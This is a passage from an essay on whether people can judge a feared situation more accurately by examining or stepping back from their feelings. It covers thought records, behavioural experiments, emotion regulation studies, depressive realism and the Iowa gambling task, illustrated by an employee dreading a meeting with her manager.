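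5. She imagines the worst happening and pictures herself coping with it. She would have some savings, and two former colleagues might help her find work.
6. She decides whether the emotion and its intensity fit the facts. Some concern fits a small risk of a serious loss, but dread at 85 out of 100 probably doesn't.

If the emotion fits the facts, Linehan advises solving the problem that caused it. If it doesn't, she advises acting against the urge that comes with it, so the employee would go to the meeting instead of calling in sick.

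The fourth step checks how likely dismissal is, and the fifth checks how bad it would be. In decision theory, these are the probability and utility of an outcome. A thought record can easily miss the second check. Someone may judge the risk correctly and still suffer because they imagine that losing a job would ruin their life.

Trials of dialectical behaviour therapy usually test a whole package of skills, so they can't show how much this exercise contributes.

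### The behavioural experiment

Thought records and fact checks use what a person already knows. In a behavioural experiment, the person does something to find out more. Warnock-Parkes and colleagues describe a patient with panic disorder who was 60% sure she would collapse in a supermarket if she felt panicky and didn't hold tightly to her trolley. She went with her therapist, carried a basket instead, and walked down the middle of the aisle, where she had nothing to lean on. She felt uncomfortable but didn't faint, and her belief fell to 20%.

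The guide divides an experiment into seven steps. The patient and therapist choose a belief and a situation that would test it, then write down a prediction whose outcome they can observe. They identify anything the patient does to prevent the feared outcome, so the patient can stop doing it. They carry out the experiment, review what happened and what it implies more generally, and plan another one. The CBT Handbook's *Behavioural experiment worksheet* (2025) also has a space to write down, before the experiment, how the person will record the outcome.

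The employee can use the meeting as her experiment. By morning her dread has returned, and she suspects it is a warning. She writes the first four rows of this table before she goes in.

| Part of the experiment | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Belief to test | "When I dread a meeting this much, I am about to lose my job." I believe this 50%. |
| Prediction | By the end of the meeting, my manager will have told me that the company is dismissing me or may do so. |
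| Test | I will go at ten and listen. I won't start by apologising for the report or begging to stay. |
| Result that would count against the belief | The meeting ends and my manager has said nothing about my losing my job. |
| What happened | My manager asked me to train a new colleague. |
| Belief afterwards | 35% |

The prediction was false, but one harmless meeting is only modest evidence against the general belief. If her dread meant a 50% chance of dismissal, half of such meetings would still end well. Five harmless meetings in a row would be stronger evidence. They would have a 3% chance of happening if the risk were 50% each time, and an 86% chance, about 27 times higher, if the risk were 3%.

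The experiment could also have confirmed her fear, because the company might have dismissed her. But she lost nothing by attending a meeting that would have taken place anyway. Other fears are dangerous to test. A person with new chest pain should see a doctor before testing their heart with a run.

### How a test can go wrong

The most common mistake on a thought record is to list the feeling as evidence. The employee might write "I feel sick about this" under "evidence for", although she has already recorded her dread two rows above. If she wants to count her dread as evidence, she should instead write down how often she has felt it before both bad and harmless meetings, such as "I felt like this before 8 of 10 bad meetings and 24 of 40 harmless ones".

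The same mistake can spoil an experiment after it has gone well. Warnock-Parkes and colleagues describe a patient who had avoided driving for years after an accident and was 80% sure that she would crash again. After a short drive with her therapist, she said only that it had felt awful. She noticed that there had been no accident only when the therapist asked, and she then put the chance of one next time at 30%. The guide therefore advises therapists not to keep asking patients how anxious they feel during an experiment, unless the belief is about anxiety itself.

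Some predictions can't fail because any outcome can be read as confirming them. The employee could decide that a friendly manager is softening the blow and an unfriendly one has lost patience with her. She can prevent this by writing down beforehand what would count against her fear. The guide gives the example of replacing "I will be boring" with "other people will look away and stop speaking to me".

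A fear about the distant future is harder to test, because no experiment this week can show that a person will never become seriously ill. Moorey explains that therapists can instead test whether a habit such as checking for symptoms or asking for reassurance makes the person less preoccupied with the fear. This tests a claim about the habit, so the person may learn that checking makes them feel worse, but not whether they are ill.

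Seeking reassurance can look like gathering evidence. Suppose the employee asks three friends whether she will be all right. They know nothing about the company's plans and would say yes whatever those plans were, so their answers have a likelihood ratio of about 1. She may feel better for ten minutes and then ask someone else. She could instead send one message to her manager, who knows what the meeting is about and might give an answer she doesn't like.

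Checking a fear can produce what looks like evidence for it. Warnock-Parkes and colleagues report that some people with panic disorder think they are going mad because the world looks unreal during an attack. They stare at an object to check that it still looks real. But staring at a fixed point makes objects look flatter to most people, so the check seems to confirm the fear.

Safety behaviours make a good result hard to interpret. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes a socially anxious woman who avoided coffee shops because she feared that people would mock her looks. As long as she stayed away, she couldn't find out that they wouldn't. Subtler precautions have the same effect. One patient in the guide brought on panic sensations during a video session to test his belief that he would faint, but the belief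 hardly changed. He had moved close to a wall and put a chair just out of the therapist's view, telling himself that these would keep him safe.

If the employee opens the meeting with a long apology and keeps her job, she may conclude that the apology saved her. She can write down her contacts the night before and still have a fair test, because having them would make dismissal easier to cope with but couldn't affect whether it happens.

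### Do experiments work better than written exercises?

*Knowing and believing* cites two studies, from 2003 and 2011, in which behavioural experiments changed beliefs more than verbal or written methods did. Their result seems plausible, since the patient in the supermarket learned something about fainting that she could not have learned by filling in a form.

Differences between countries also suggest that behavioral experiments help. *Efficacy of Behavioral Experiments in Cognitive Therapy for Social Anxiety Disorder* (Clément, Lin and Stangier, 2019) compares trials of the same therapy for social anxiety. Compared with no treatment, the therapy reduced symptoms by 1.56 standard deviations in English trials and 0.97 in German and Swedish ones. English therapists mostly had 90-minute sessions, which gave them time to run experiments outside the office. In one large German trial, most sessions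 lasted 50 minutes, and therapists carried out an average of 1.7 experiments per patient, though the manual recommended 6. But the therapists also differed in training and enthusiasm, so the experiments may not explain the gap.

Clément and colleagues therefore planned a trial with 60 patients. One group would test their beliefs through experiments, while the other would examine theirs through discussion and written thought records. Both groups would get the same total hours of therapy, with similar early and late stages.

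In results published in 2025, patients who did experiments had 0.55 standard deviations less social anxiety at the end, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). With only 30 people in each group, the trial was too small to distinguish a useful advantage from chance. Six months later, the group that did experiments was clearly better at managing emotions about social situations, though this was a secondary measure.

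Much larger trials have examined cognitive restructuring, which means identifying gloomy thoughts and replacing them with more realistic ones, often with a thought record. *Cognitive behavioral therapy skills via a smartphone app for subthreshold depression* (2025) reports a trial of 3,936 adults with mild symptoms of depression. Researchers randomly assigned them to learn one or two of five skills through an app, or to one of three control groups. This let the researchers estimate what each skill contributed.

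After six weeks, learning cognitive restructuring had reduced symptoms of depression by 0.27 standard deviations. Scheduling more pleasant activities had reduced them by 0.38, although it didn't involve weighing evidence. Moorey cites a 2021 analysis of 45 studies of depression that also found the two methods about equally effective. So people seem to feel somewhat better after examining their thoughts, but they can get a similar benefit without examining them.

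Every skill in the app reduced depression more than any control condition did, but the advantage was smallest over people who only filled in a weekly questionnaire about their symptoms. On a separate measure of mental wellbeing, cognitive restructuring did no better than the questionnaire. Some of the benefit of a thought record may come simply from tracking one's feelings.

### Does therapy change emotional reasoning?

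Berle and colleagues measured whether people stopped treating feelings as evidence, which none of these trials did. They worked at an Australian clinic offering cognitive behavioural therapy, which combines work on thoughts with work on behaviour. They assessed 36 people with anxiety disorders before therapy, and had complete data for 25 of them after it ended or after 12 sessions, whichever came first. The median number of sessions between the two assessments was 9.

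The patients improved a great deal. On scales that run from 0 to 63, their average anxiety fell from 23 to 12 and their average depression from 23 to 14. But they reasoned from their feelings about as much as before. The table shows, for six questions, how much higher they rated imagined scenes when the script included anxiety.

| What patients rated | Difference before therapy | Difference afterwards |
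|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the scene was | 18.1 | 19.2 |
| How negative it was | 20.8 | 22.5 |
| How likely something bad was | 16.7 | 14.6 |
| How likely they were to be unable to cope | 14.6 | 13.2 |
| How incompetent it suggested they were | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| How bad the worst outcome was | 14.1 | 12.1 |

After therapy, patients were much less inclined to think that feeling anxious showed they were incompetent, and this was the only statistically significant change. They were still as inclined to think that feeling anxious showed they were in danger.

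This study was small, and Berle and colleagues point out that it could have detected only very large changes. The therapists did not follow a set programme, and nobody recorded whether they had discussed emotional reasoning with their patients. Many patients also remembered the scripts, so they may have repeated their earlier answers. The study had no control group, so we can't be sure that therapy caused the fall in anxiety.

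Still, the result makes sense, because a person who always takes anxiety as a sign of danger will see less danger once they feel less anxious, even if they trust the feeling as much as ever. They may then be vulnerable the next time something makes them anxious. Therapists can perhaps change the habit by targeting it directly. In *Reducing emotional reasoning* (Lommen, Engelhard and colleagues, 2013), spider-fearful people who were trained to go by the facts scored lower on emotional reasoning afterwards.

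### Feeling better and being right

Trials of therapy mostly measure distress. The depression questionnaire in the app trial, for example, measures symptoms and can't show whether someone's beliefs about their job or marriage are true. This is a sensible way to judge a treatment, since people usually seek therapy because they are suffering. But a successful trial of thought records doesn't show that the records make people's beliefs more accurate.

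Draheim and Anderson (2021), in *Does cognitive behavioral therapy for anxiety disorders improve threat reappraisal?*, combined 19 trials with 1,594 participants to examine whether therapy changes exaggerated judgements of threat. Measuring these judgements brings us closer to knowing whether patients' beliefs are accurate, but a lower estimate of threat is not always more accurate. To tell whether a patient's estimate has improved, researchers need to know the real risk or wait to see what happens.

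A person could test the predictions that come with a feeling by stating them as probabilities and scoring them against what happens. One common method, the Brier score, takes the difference between each estimate and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and averages the results. Lower scores are better. Suppose 100 employees each dread a meeting, and the company dismisses 3 of them. If all 100 had estimated an 80% chance of dismissal, their score would be 0.622. It would be 0.0291 if they had all estimated 3%, and 0.0300 if they had all been certain they were safe.

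A therapy that moved everyone's estimate from 80% to 0% would therefore remove almost all of this error and leave them slightly too optimistic. They would probably score better on a distress questionnaire at 0% than at 3%. But an employee who was certain of keeping her job wouldn't write down her contacts, a precaution worth taking at 3%. Too much optimism is hardest to notice when the disaster is rare, because the person will usually turn out to be right.

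Therapists don't always aim at the truth. Moorey distinguishes whether a thought is realistic from whether it helps. A tightrope walker who thinks "If I fall I will die" is right, but the thought won't help him cross. Someone with multiple sclerosis may hope unrealistically for a cure, and that hope may get them out of bed in the morning. Moorey advises therapists to be flexible and to consider the hope's drawbacks, such as time spent searching for cures instead of with family.

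Behavioural experiments can also favour a hopeful conclusion. Warnock-Parkes and colleagues suggest that, when several beliefs are equally strong and troublesome, therapists might start with one that is easier to disprove, to give the patient an early success. This may be good therapy, but someone who tests only their least plausible fears will overestimate how often their fears are wrong. The employee should also write down the worries she suspects are true.

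### Are depressed people more realistic?

The worry that therapy replaces gloomy errors with cheerful ones would be more serious if gloomy people were right. In 1979, the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson reported some evidence that they are. They gave students a button that might or might not control a light, and asked how much control they had. As *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* describes, students who were not depressed thought they had some control even when they had none, while depressed students gave estimates closer to zero. Psychologists call this greater accuracy *depressive realism*.

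The effect looks much smaller when researchers combine the studies. *Moderately more than you wanted to know*, a blog post on the subject, quotes a 2012 meta-analysis by Moore and Fresco of 75 studies with 7,305 people, which found an overall effect of only 0.07 standard deviations. Both groups were too positive on average, depressed people by 0.14 standard deviations and the others by 0.29. The effect was only 0.03 in studies that had an objective standard for the right answer, and these studies can best show who was realistic.

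Dev, Moore and colleagues tried to reproduce the original result in *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022) and could not. People who were not depressed did not overestimate their control, which is the illusion that depressed people were supposed to lack. Alloy replied that the study differed too much from the 1979 one to count as a direct replication. The original effect may still occur under the particular conditions of the 1979 study, but there is little support for the idea that depressed people see the world as it is.

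Even if the effect were reliable, it would be narrow, because judging whether a button controls a light is unlike judging whether a marriage will last. A depressed person who slightly underestimates everything would also look accurate on any task where most people are too optimistic, because the two biases could cancel out.

Forecasts of real events are a better comparison for the employee. The blog post describes a study in which people predicted results at the 2010 football World Cup. The more depressed forecasters were less accurate, mainly because they neglected base rates, and they strayed furthest from those rates when an event was unlikely. The employee makes the same mistake when she gives an 80% chance to something that happens at 2 in 100 such meetings.

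## Does stepping back from a feeling, or finding its cause, improve judgement?

On the evening before the meeting, the employee could work on her dread instead of examining the evidence. Psychologists have studied several ways of doing this.

| Technique | What she might say to herself | What is supposed to change |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the emotion | "This is dread." | How strong the feeling is |
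| Self-distancing | "How will this evening look to me in ten years?" | How close the event seems |
| Defusion | "I am having the thought that they are going to dismiss me." | How far she takes the thought for a fact |
| Reappraisal | "Losing this job might push me to find a better one." | What the event means to her |
| Finding the cause | "I slept for three hours, and I feel like this whenever I'm tired." | How much weight she gives the feeling |

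People who say that one of these techniques works may mean any of three things. Suppose the employee rates her dread at 85 out of 100 and puts her chance of dismissal at 80%, when it is really about 3%. If her dread falls to 40, she feels better. If she gives the same estimate after a bad night as after a good one, she is less swayed by an unrelated feeling. If her estimate moves closer to 3%, she is judging more accurately. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, if she estimates 80% after good and bad nights alike, tiredness isn't affecting her estimate, but she is still badly wrong.

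### Naming the emotion

Psychologists call putting a feeling into words *affect labelling*. Much of the early evidence on it came from brain scans. In a typical experiment, people look at an angry face. In one task they match it to the word "angry", and in another they match it to a picture of another angry face. Lieberman (2007) describes studies in which the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, was less active when people chose words.

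A scan doesn't show whether people feel better, so Lieberman, Inagaki and colleagues (2011), in *Subjective Responses to Emotional Stimuli During Labeling, Reappraisal, and Distraction*, asked 28 students how distressing they found unpleasant pictures. The average rating was 6.64 out of 9 when the students just looked, and 6.25 when they labelled each picture by choosing a word for it. In two further studies the difference was smaller, at 0.22 and 0.24 points. The students were probably not just saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, because people who only imagined the task expected labelling to increase distress. Labelling also made pleasant pictures slightly less enjoyable.

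However, the words described the pictures, not the students' feelings. For a picture of a person in tears, for example, a student might choose "crying" over "bomb". Constantinou, Van Den Houte and colleagues (2014) found in *Can words heal?* that neutral descriptions of pictures also weakened people's feelings, so the benefit may come from having something to do. In Lieberman and colleagues' third study, thinking about something else made students feel better by as much as choosing words did.

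Ariely, Mokady and colleagues (2026), in *Affect Labeling and Reappraisal as an Emotion Regulation Strategy*, asked people to type the emotion they felt most strongly. In two experiments, 111 and 115 people looked at 24 unpleasant pictures, then saw them again under different instructions. People who reappraised made up a story about each picture that made them feel better. The table shows how much unpleasant feelings changed between the two viewings, on a scale from 1 to 7.

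| What people did the second time | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Just looked | +0.07 | +0.06 |
| Named their emotion | +0.19 | +0.19 |
| Reappraised | −1.32 | −0.68 |
| Named their emotion, then reappraised | −0.10 | +0.07 |

Naming an emotion did not help, and people who named it first got almost no benefit from reappraisal. The difference between reappraising alone and naming first was 1.32 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.86 in the second. Nook, Satpute and Ochsner (2021), in *Emotion Naming Impedes Both Cognitive Reappraisal and Mindful Acceptance Strategies*, had already reported the same interference. They suggest that when people name a feeling, they settle on their first interpretation of what caused it. Ariely and colleagues' result may have a simpler explanation. Everyone had 12 seconds for each picture, so people who had to type a word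 had less time to think of a story.

The employee may not feel much calmer after naming her dread. Naming it might still help her notice that "I feel dread" and "they are going to dismiss me" are different statements, but these experiments didn't measure that.

### Self-distancing

The psychologists Ethan Kross and Özlem Ayduk have studied what happens when people think about an upsetting event as an outside observer would. According to *Adaptive Reflection on Negative Emotional Experiences*, people can do this by picturing themselves from the outside, referring to themselves in the third person, or looking back from an imagined future. This is meant to let them think about the event without reliving it.

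Distancing seems to make people feel better. *Unpacking reappraisal*, a review that combined the results of many experiments, found that distancing reduced negative feelings and that its effect did not differ reliably from that of reinterpreting the event. Thinking more abstractly, which often goes along with distancing, seems to have a limited effect. *Emotion Regulation by Psychological Distance and Level of Abstraction* (2022) found that abstract thinking weakened basic emotions, such as fear, by 0.2 standard deviations and did not reliably weaken more complex ones.

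It is less clear that people understand an event better from a distance. In *Effects of positive reappraisal and self-distancing*, an experiment with about 380 people, instructions to step back made a bad experience feel 0.50 standard deviations further away. But people who stepped back were no more likely to see the experience differently. They also spent slightly more time going over what had happened, though the researchers had expected them to spend less.

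In *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All*, Mayiwar and Björklund (2021) ran three studies, with 1,483 people in total, on whether distancing keeps fear from affecting unrelated choices. In one task, a company is about to lay off 6,000 workers, and people choose between a plan that is certain to save 2,000 jobs and a plan with a one-third chance of saving all 6,000. Among people who rarely distanced themselves from bad events, those who were more fearful leaned towards safe options like the first plan. This link was weaker among people who distanced themselves more.

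A second study also found that distancing changed the link between fear and choice. But both studies compared people who were more or less fearful by temperament. In the third study, Mayiwar and Björklund had people think about something that currently frightened or angered them, either up close or from a distance. The emotion did not change how much risk they took, whether they thought about it up close or from a distance.

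### Defusion

Cognitive defusion is a technique from acceptance and commitment therapy, which the psychologist Steven Hayes and his colleagues developed. The employee would put "I am having the thought that" in front of "they are going to dismiss me" and let the thought stay, without arguing with it or looking for evidence as she would on a thought record. Saying the longer sentence may remind her that she has had a thought and not received news. But that sentence is true whatever the company intends, so she learns nothing from it about what will happen tomorrow.

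Another defusion exercise is to repeat an upsetting word aloud as fast as possible. In 2004, the psychologist Akihiko Masuda and colleagues had eight people do this with a one-word version of a negative thought about themselves, such as "stupid". The thought then bothered them less and seemed less believable than it did after they had distracted themselves. Repeating a statement usually makes it seem truer, but a single word repeated very fast soon sounds like noise.

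The fall in believability does not show that people's judgement had improved, because nobody had examined whether the thought was true. The exercise could presumably weaken belief in an accurate thought too. For example, a driver who has had four glasses of wine should not use it on the thought "I'm too drunk to drive".

Mindfulness exercises also ask people to observe their thoughts and feelings without reacting to them. Zangri, Andreu and colleagues (2022) combined 43 laboratory studies in which researchers changed people's moods, and found that mindfulness helped by only 0.15 standard deviations. If defusion works similarly, a single short exercise probably won't relieve much of the employee's dread.

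### Reappraisal

Reappraisal means thinking about a situation differently in order to feel differently about it. In 2021, an international network of laboratories reported a trial of reappraisal carried out during the COVID-19 pandemic. *The Psychological Science Accelerator's COVID-19 rapid-response dataset* explains that the trial taught two methods, reconstrual (finding another way to interpret the situation) and repurposing (looking for something good that might come of it). *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* reports that this brief online training reduced negative emotions about the pandemic and increased positive ones among 21,644 people.

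Some of the apparent benefit of reappraisal may come from people giving the answer they think researchers want. In Lieberman and colleagues' second study, average distress was 6.03 when students just looked at the pictures and 5.24 when they reappraised them. But the on-screen instruction was "decrease emotion", which made the expected result fairly obvious.

The benefit may also be short-lived. One or two days after Ariely and colleagues' experiments, people who had reappraised the pictures felt no better about them than other participants did. This time they were told only to look at the pictures, so they may not have reappraised them again. Ariely and colleagues cite other research in which the benefit lasted at least a day when another person helped with the reappraisal.

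Reappraisal may make people less swayed by unrelated feelings. Mayiwar and Björklund describe an experiment by Heilman and colleagues in which people watched a frightening or disgusting film and then played two gambling games. The fear and disgust affected people's play less if they had reappraised the film while watching it.

But an interpretation can be comforting without being likely. Ariely and colleagues had judges check the stories people made up, and the judges accepted any that were new and could make the person feel better. In the Tumblr exercise, people complete the sentence "This could get better because...", which they can do in almost any situation. The employee could calm herself by deciding, without evidence, that her manager wants to promote her. Thinking "If I lose this job, I have savings and could probably find another" might calm her just as much, and she can check whether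 it's true.

### Finding the cause

In the early misattribution experiments, researchers pointed out a possible cause of people's moods. *The Emotionally Intelligent Decision Maker*, a 2013 paper by the psychologists Jeremy Yip and Stéphane Côté, reported two experiments on whether some people are good at finding the cause themselves. Yip and Côté used a standard test of emotional intelligence to measure how well people understood emotions, including their causes.

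In the first of the experiments, as described in Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, 108 students had a minute to prepare either a speech, which they expected to give on camera, or a shopping list. They then chose between $1 for certain and a one-in-ten chance of $10. Among the students who had prepared a speech, 16.7% of those with low scores for understanding emotions took the gamble, compared with 48.3% of those with high scores. The difference was much smaller among the students who had written shopping lists.

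In the second experiment, 132 people could ask for information about a flu vaccination clinic, and Yip and Côté counted not asking as the riskier choice. Some participants first heard that preparing a speech tends to make people anxious. The table shows how many of those who prepared a speech made the riskier choice.

| Understanding of emotions | Heard nothing about the cause | Heard that the speech could make them anxious |
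|---|---|---|
| Lower | 7.3% | 46% |
| Higher | 65.9% | 49.8% |

Once people knew where their anxiety might have come from, those who understood emotions less well chose much like the others. But the experiments were small, and later work makes such large effects hard to believe. *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026) reports a study of 7,000 people in which film clips strongly affected emotions but had no detectable effect on the risks people took with real money. The study did not measure how well people understood emotions, but if anxiety had discouraged half of them from taking risks as strongly as it seemed to in the 2013 experiments, average risk-taking should have changed.

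Other studies have found an effect, but not a consistent one. Masters (2025), in *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over*, found that unrelated emotions affected how people valued risky options, but only among men. Researchers commonly find that fear makes people more cautious. *The influence of fear on risk taking*, by Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, combined 136 results from 9,544 people, but it included studies of people who were anxious by temperament or had an anxiety disorder. Lasting anxiety may be linked to caution even if a frightening film doesn't make anyone more cautious.

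Research on emotional intelligence doesn't clearly support Yip and Côté either. *Evidence on the Relationship Between Emotional Intelligence and Risk Behavior* (Sánchez-López, Fernández-Berrocal and colleagues, 2022) found no link between emotional intelligence and risk-taking in finance or gambling. In *Risk-taking propensity and emotional intelligence* (Megías-Robles, Sánchez-López and colleagues, 2024), people with higher emotional intelligence took fewer risks, especially when they saw frightened faces. In Yip and Côté's 2013 study, by contrast, the anxious people who understood emotions better took more risks.

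Finding a cause may not make people feel better. In *The misattribution of emotions and the error-related negativity* (2018), researchers tried to get participants to blame their arousal on something else, but the participants' anxiety did not fall. The employee might likewise trace her dread to her bad night and still feel it, but give it less weight.

Yip recommends asking what you feel, what is causing it, and whether it is relevant to your decision. The feeling may be relevant. In an interview with the Rotman School of Management, Côté says that anxiety caused by thinking through the decision itself can be a useful sign that caution is needed.

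### Hungry and angry

Finding the cause of a feeling can also show people what they need. John Wentworth's blog post *Generalized Hangriness* (johnswentworth, 2025) starts from the word "hangry", meaning angry because of hunger. Hangry people think those around them are being stupid or inconsiderate, and often change their minds after a meal. They were wrong about the other people, but they did need food.

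Wentworth generalises this, saying that emotions make claims that can be true or false. For example, when someone keeps texting him at work, he gets angry and it seems to him that they are being inconsiderate. That is probably false if they couldn't have known he was busy, and probably true if he has often asked them to stop. A reader, Fiora Sunshine, objects that it would be clearer to say that emotions make people claim things. Another reader, Kaj Sotala, replies that a person can have the feeling without accepting the claim, as when a man fears a spider he knows is harmless.

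According to *Generalized Hangriness*, an emotion that comes with a false claim can still be informative. Wentworth imagines being furious after three hours with badly documented software. The software may well be bad, but bad software doesn't usually make him this angry. The extra anger suggests that he is tired and should take a break, nap or eat something.

A reader called Elizabeth offers different advice for people who suppress their anger or avoid conflict. She thinks hungry people overreact, but not to random things. By noticing what makes them angry when they are hungry, people who avoid conflict may discover something that also bothers them the rest of the time. She still recommends eating before acting on it. Another reader, Benquo, makes an exception for people who ignore problems once they have eaten, because they might do better to act while they are still hungry.

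Pleasant feelings can mislead people in the same way. Said Achmiz, also replying to the post, gives the example of being satisfied with a job you have done badly.

Wentworth suggests a test for a couple who are arguing. The angry partner eats something, and they discuss the complaint afterwards if the anger is still there. If the anger has gone, hunger was probably part of the cause, though waiting twenty minutes without eating might have had the same effect. The complaint may still be justified, for example if the partner who was angry does all the washing-up.

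### Overcorrection

As Schwarz warns, people who discount a feeling with no other information to go on usually adjust their judgement too far.

Suppose a woman with a headache looks round a house and gives it 4 out of 10, when on a better day she would have given it 6. She blames the headache for most of her dislike and adds 4 points, so her new score of 8 is 2 points too high instead of 2 too low. If she had listed what she needed beforehand, such as three bedrooms and a short journey to work, she could score the house again without guessing how much the headache had lowered her score.

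Among the people who distanced themselves most in Mayiwar and Björklund's first two studies, the more fearful, oddly, took more risks than the less fearful. The more fearful people may have known that they tend to worry and overcorrected for it. Nobody asked them how they had decided, so this is only a guess.

The employee can avoid the problem because she knows roughly how often unexplained meetings end in dismissal. If she concludes that her dread came entirely from her bad night, she should go back to that base rate of 2%, not to zero.

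### Do people judge more accurately?

Most of these experiments can show that a feeling has less influence on people's choices, but not that their judgement has improved, because the choices had no right answer. A one-in-ten chance of $10 is worth $1 on average, the same as the certain dollar. Both plans for the 6,000 workers save 2,000 jobs on average. Yip points out that avoiding the flu clinic was riskier but not necessarily wiser.

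The evidence for distancing is a little more direct. Mayiwar and Björklund cite a study by Sun and colleagues in which people who took an outside observer's perspective weighted probabilities more accurately. They also cite experiments by Raue and colleagues, with students, doctors and hotel managers, on how wording affects choices. Saving 2,000 of 6,000 jobs is the same outcome as losing 4,000, so describing a plan one way or the other should not change whether people choose it. The wording affected people less when the situation was further away in time or place, or concerned someone else. But Raue and colleagues changed how distant the situations were and did not teach anyone to step back from their feelings, and people can make consistent choices that are still wrong.

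The best evidence on understanding emotions comes from *The roles of ability emotional intelligence in predicting affective decision-making*, a study of 149 people. Those who understood emotions better made better choices in two card games. In one, the Iowa Gambling Task, players gradually learn which decks lose money in the long run. This is only a correlation, and players' feelings during the game mostly come from the game itself. Players who understand their emotions may win more because they act on a bad feeling about a deck, not because they ignore irrelevant feelings.

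The experiments on naming, defusion and reappraisal measured how people felt, what they chose or how believable a thought seemed, but did not compare their beliefs with the facts. Feeling calmer can also make a belief less accurate. In their third study, Mayiwar and Björklund found that people who thought about a problem from a distance made more optimistic estimates of risk, apparently because they were less afraid. More optimism would help the employee, who starts at 80%, but a smoker who already plays down the danger of smoking would feel better while becoming more wrong about the risk.

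## When does setting feelings aside make judgement worse?

Feeling calmer can make people too optimistic about a risk. The neurologist Antonio Damasio makes the stronger claim that people who lose certain emotional signals make bad decisions even if they can still reason well. If he is right, the employee would not judge her situation better by feeling nothing.

### The Iowa gambling task

Damasio worked with patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain behind the forehead. Many had normal intelligence but made disastrous choices about money and work. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he explained this with the *somatic marker hypothesis* ("somatic" means bodily). When a choice turns out badly, the body reacts, and the person comes to associate that reaction with the choice. The next time they consider it, they feel a weaker form of that reaction, such as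 a tightening stomach, which steers them away. Damasio thought his patients no longer got this warning.

His colleague Antoine Bechara and others tested the idea with a card game, now called the Iowa gambling task. *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (Maia and McClelland, 2004) describes the rules. Players take 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Each card wins $100 in two of the decks and $50 in the other two, but some cards also carry a loss. In one of the $100 decks, the first nine cards carry no loss and the tenth costs $1,250. By then the player has won $1,000, so they are $250 down, an average loss of $25 a card. The $50 decks have smaller losses, and players gain an average of $25 a card from them.

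The best-known result comes from *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (Bechara et al., 1997). Healthy players began to make good choices before they realised which strategy worked best. They also began to sweat slightly more when considering a risky deck, before they could say that it was risky. The patients never developed this response, and they kept choosing badly even after they knew the right strategy.

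If healthy people's bodies can detect a bad deck before they know it is bad, the employee's dread might be a sign of something real about the meeting.

### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland suspected that the players had known more than they said. Bechara and colleagues had stopped the game periodically and asked players to say all they knew about it and how they felt about it. A player with only a tentative idea might not mention it. Maia and McClelland put these questions to 20 students and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire, which asked them to rate each deck, estimate its average result and name the deck they would choose if they had to stick with one.

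Most students who got the detailed questions could pick out a good deck when first asked, after 20 cards. Their answers were, if anything, better than their choices. Maia and McClelland also counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks that had done best for that player so far. The $100 decks do better early in the game, so a player who prefers them then is following the evidence.

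These results show that players had enough knowledge to choose well, but not that they used it. *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* (Fernie and Tunney, 2013) describes a study in which detailed questions made players aware of the good decks sooner but did not make them choose those decks sooner. If awareness drove their choices, the players should have started choosing the good decks sooner too.

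Fernie and Tunney repeated Maia and McClelland's experiment with 32 people and measured their skin responses too. After about 40 cards, most players knew enough to choose well. Before that point, their skin responses did not differ between the good decks and the bad ones. Fernie and Tunney add that in the 1997 experiment, the difference in skin responses before choices was never statistically significant.

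The meaning of the sweating is also unclear. The bad decks have the largest wins and losses, so players might sweat because more is at stake. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment by Tomb and colleagues in which the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players sweated more before choosing those decks, yet still preferred them. Damasio and his colleagues replied that the sweating might signal a good feeling in that version and a bad one in the original. But the brain would then need another signal to tell the two feelings apart.

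The patients may instead have played poorly because they have trouble changing a habit, rather than trouble sensing danger. The bad $100 decks look best at first, so a player has to abandon an early preference. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah shuffled the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with the same kind of brain damage played about as well as healthy people. Bechara and colleagues answered that a bodily "stop signal" might be what lets healthy people change the habit, according to *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (Wright and Rakow, 2023).

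*Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined studies of healthy players. Those with stronger skin responses before their choices tended to play better, with a correlation of 0.22 across 15 studies, which would explain about 5% of the differences in how well people played. The difference in response between good and bad decks was smaller still (0.10, from eight studies), and studies that found nothing had probably gone unpublished. Wright and Rakow ran two experiments with a different game and 36 people in each. Skin responses did not reliably predict good choices, though groups this small could easily miss a weak effect.

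### When the patients did better

Damasio also helped run an experiment in which a lack of emotion was an advantage. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues gave people $20 and 20 chances to invest $1 on a coin toss. They lost the dollar on heads and received $2.50 on tails. Investing was worth $1.25 on average, so it was better than keeping the dollar.

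| | Patients with damage to emotional areas (15) | Healthy people (19) |
|---|---|---|
| Invested, all rounds | 83.7% | 57.6% |
| Invested after losing the previous round | 85.2% | 40.5% |
| Average final amount | $25.70 | $22.80 |

All of these patients had done badly at the Iowa gambling task. Shiv and colleagues suggest that emotion may help when people don't know the odds and get in the way when they do. The two games also differ in whether players can learn from a loss. A large loss from a deck of cards is evidence about that deck, so it makes sense to be warier of it. In the coin-toss game, the healthy players became warier after losing even though one toss has no bearing on the next.

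So even if Damasio is right about the card game, a player's unease is useful only because losses from that deck produced it. The experiments are a reason to pay attention to feelings that come from repeated experience like this, but they don't show that a feeling is reliable whatever caused it. The employee's dread didn't come from a series of past dismissals.

### Nurses and stock traders

Experts often have feelings they can't explain, and they may lose something valuable if they ignore them. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to this question from opposite sides. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements go wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters whose intuitions were often right. They expected to disagree, but Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed that people can develop a skilled intuition only under two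 conditions:

1. The surroundings are regular enough to provide reliable cues to what is happening or about to happen.
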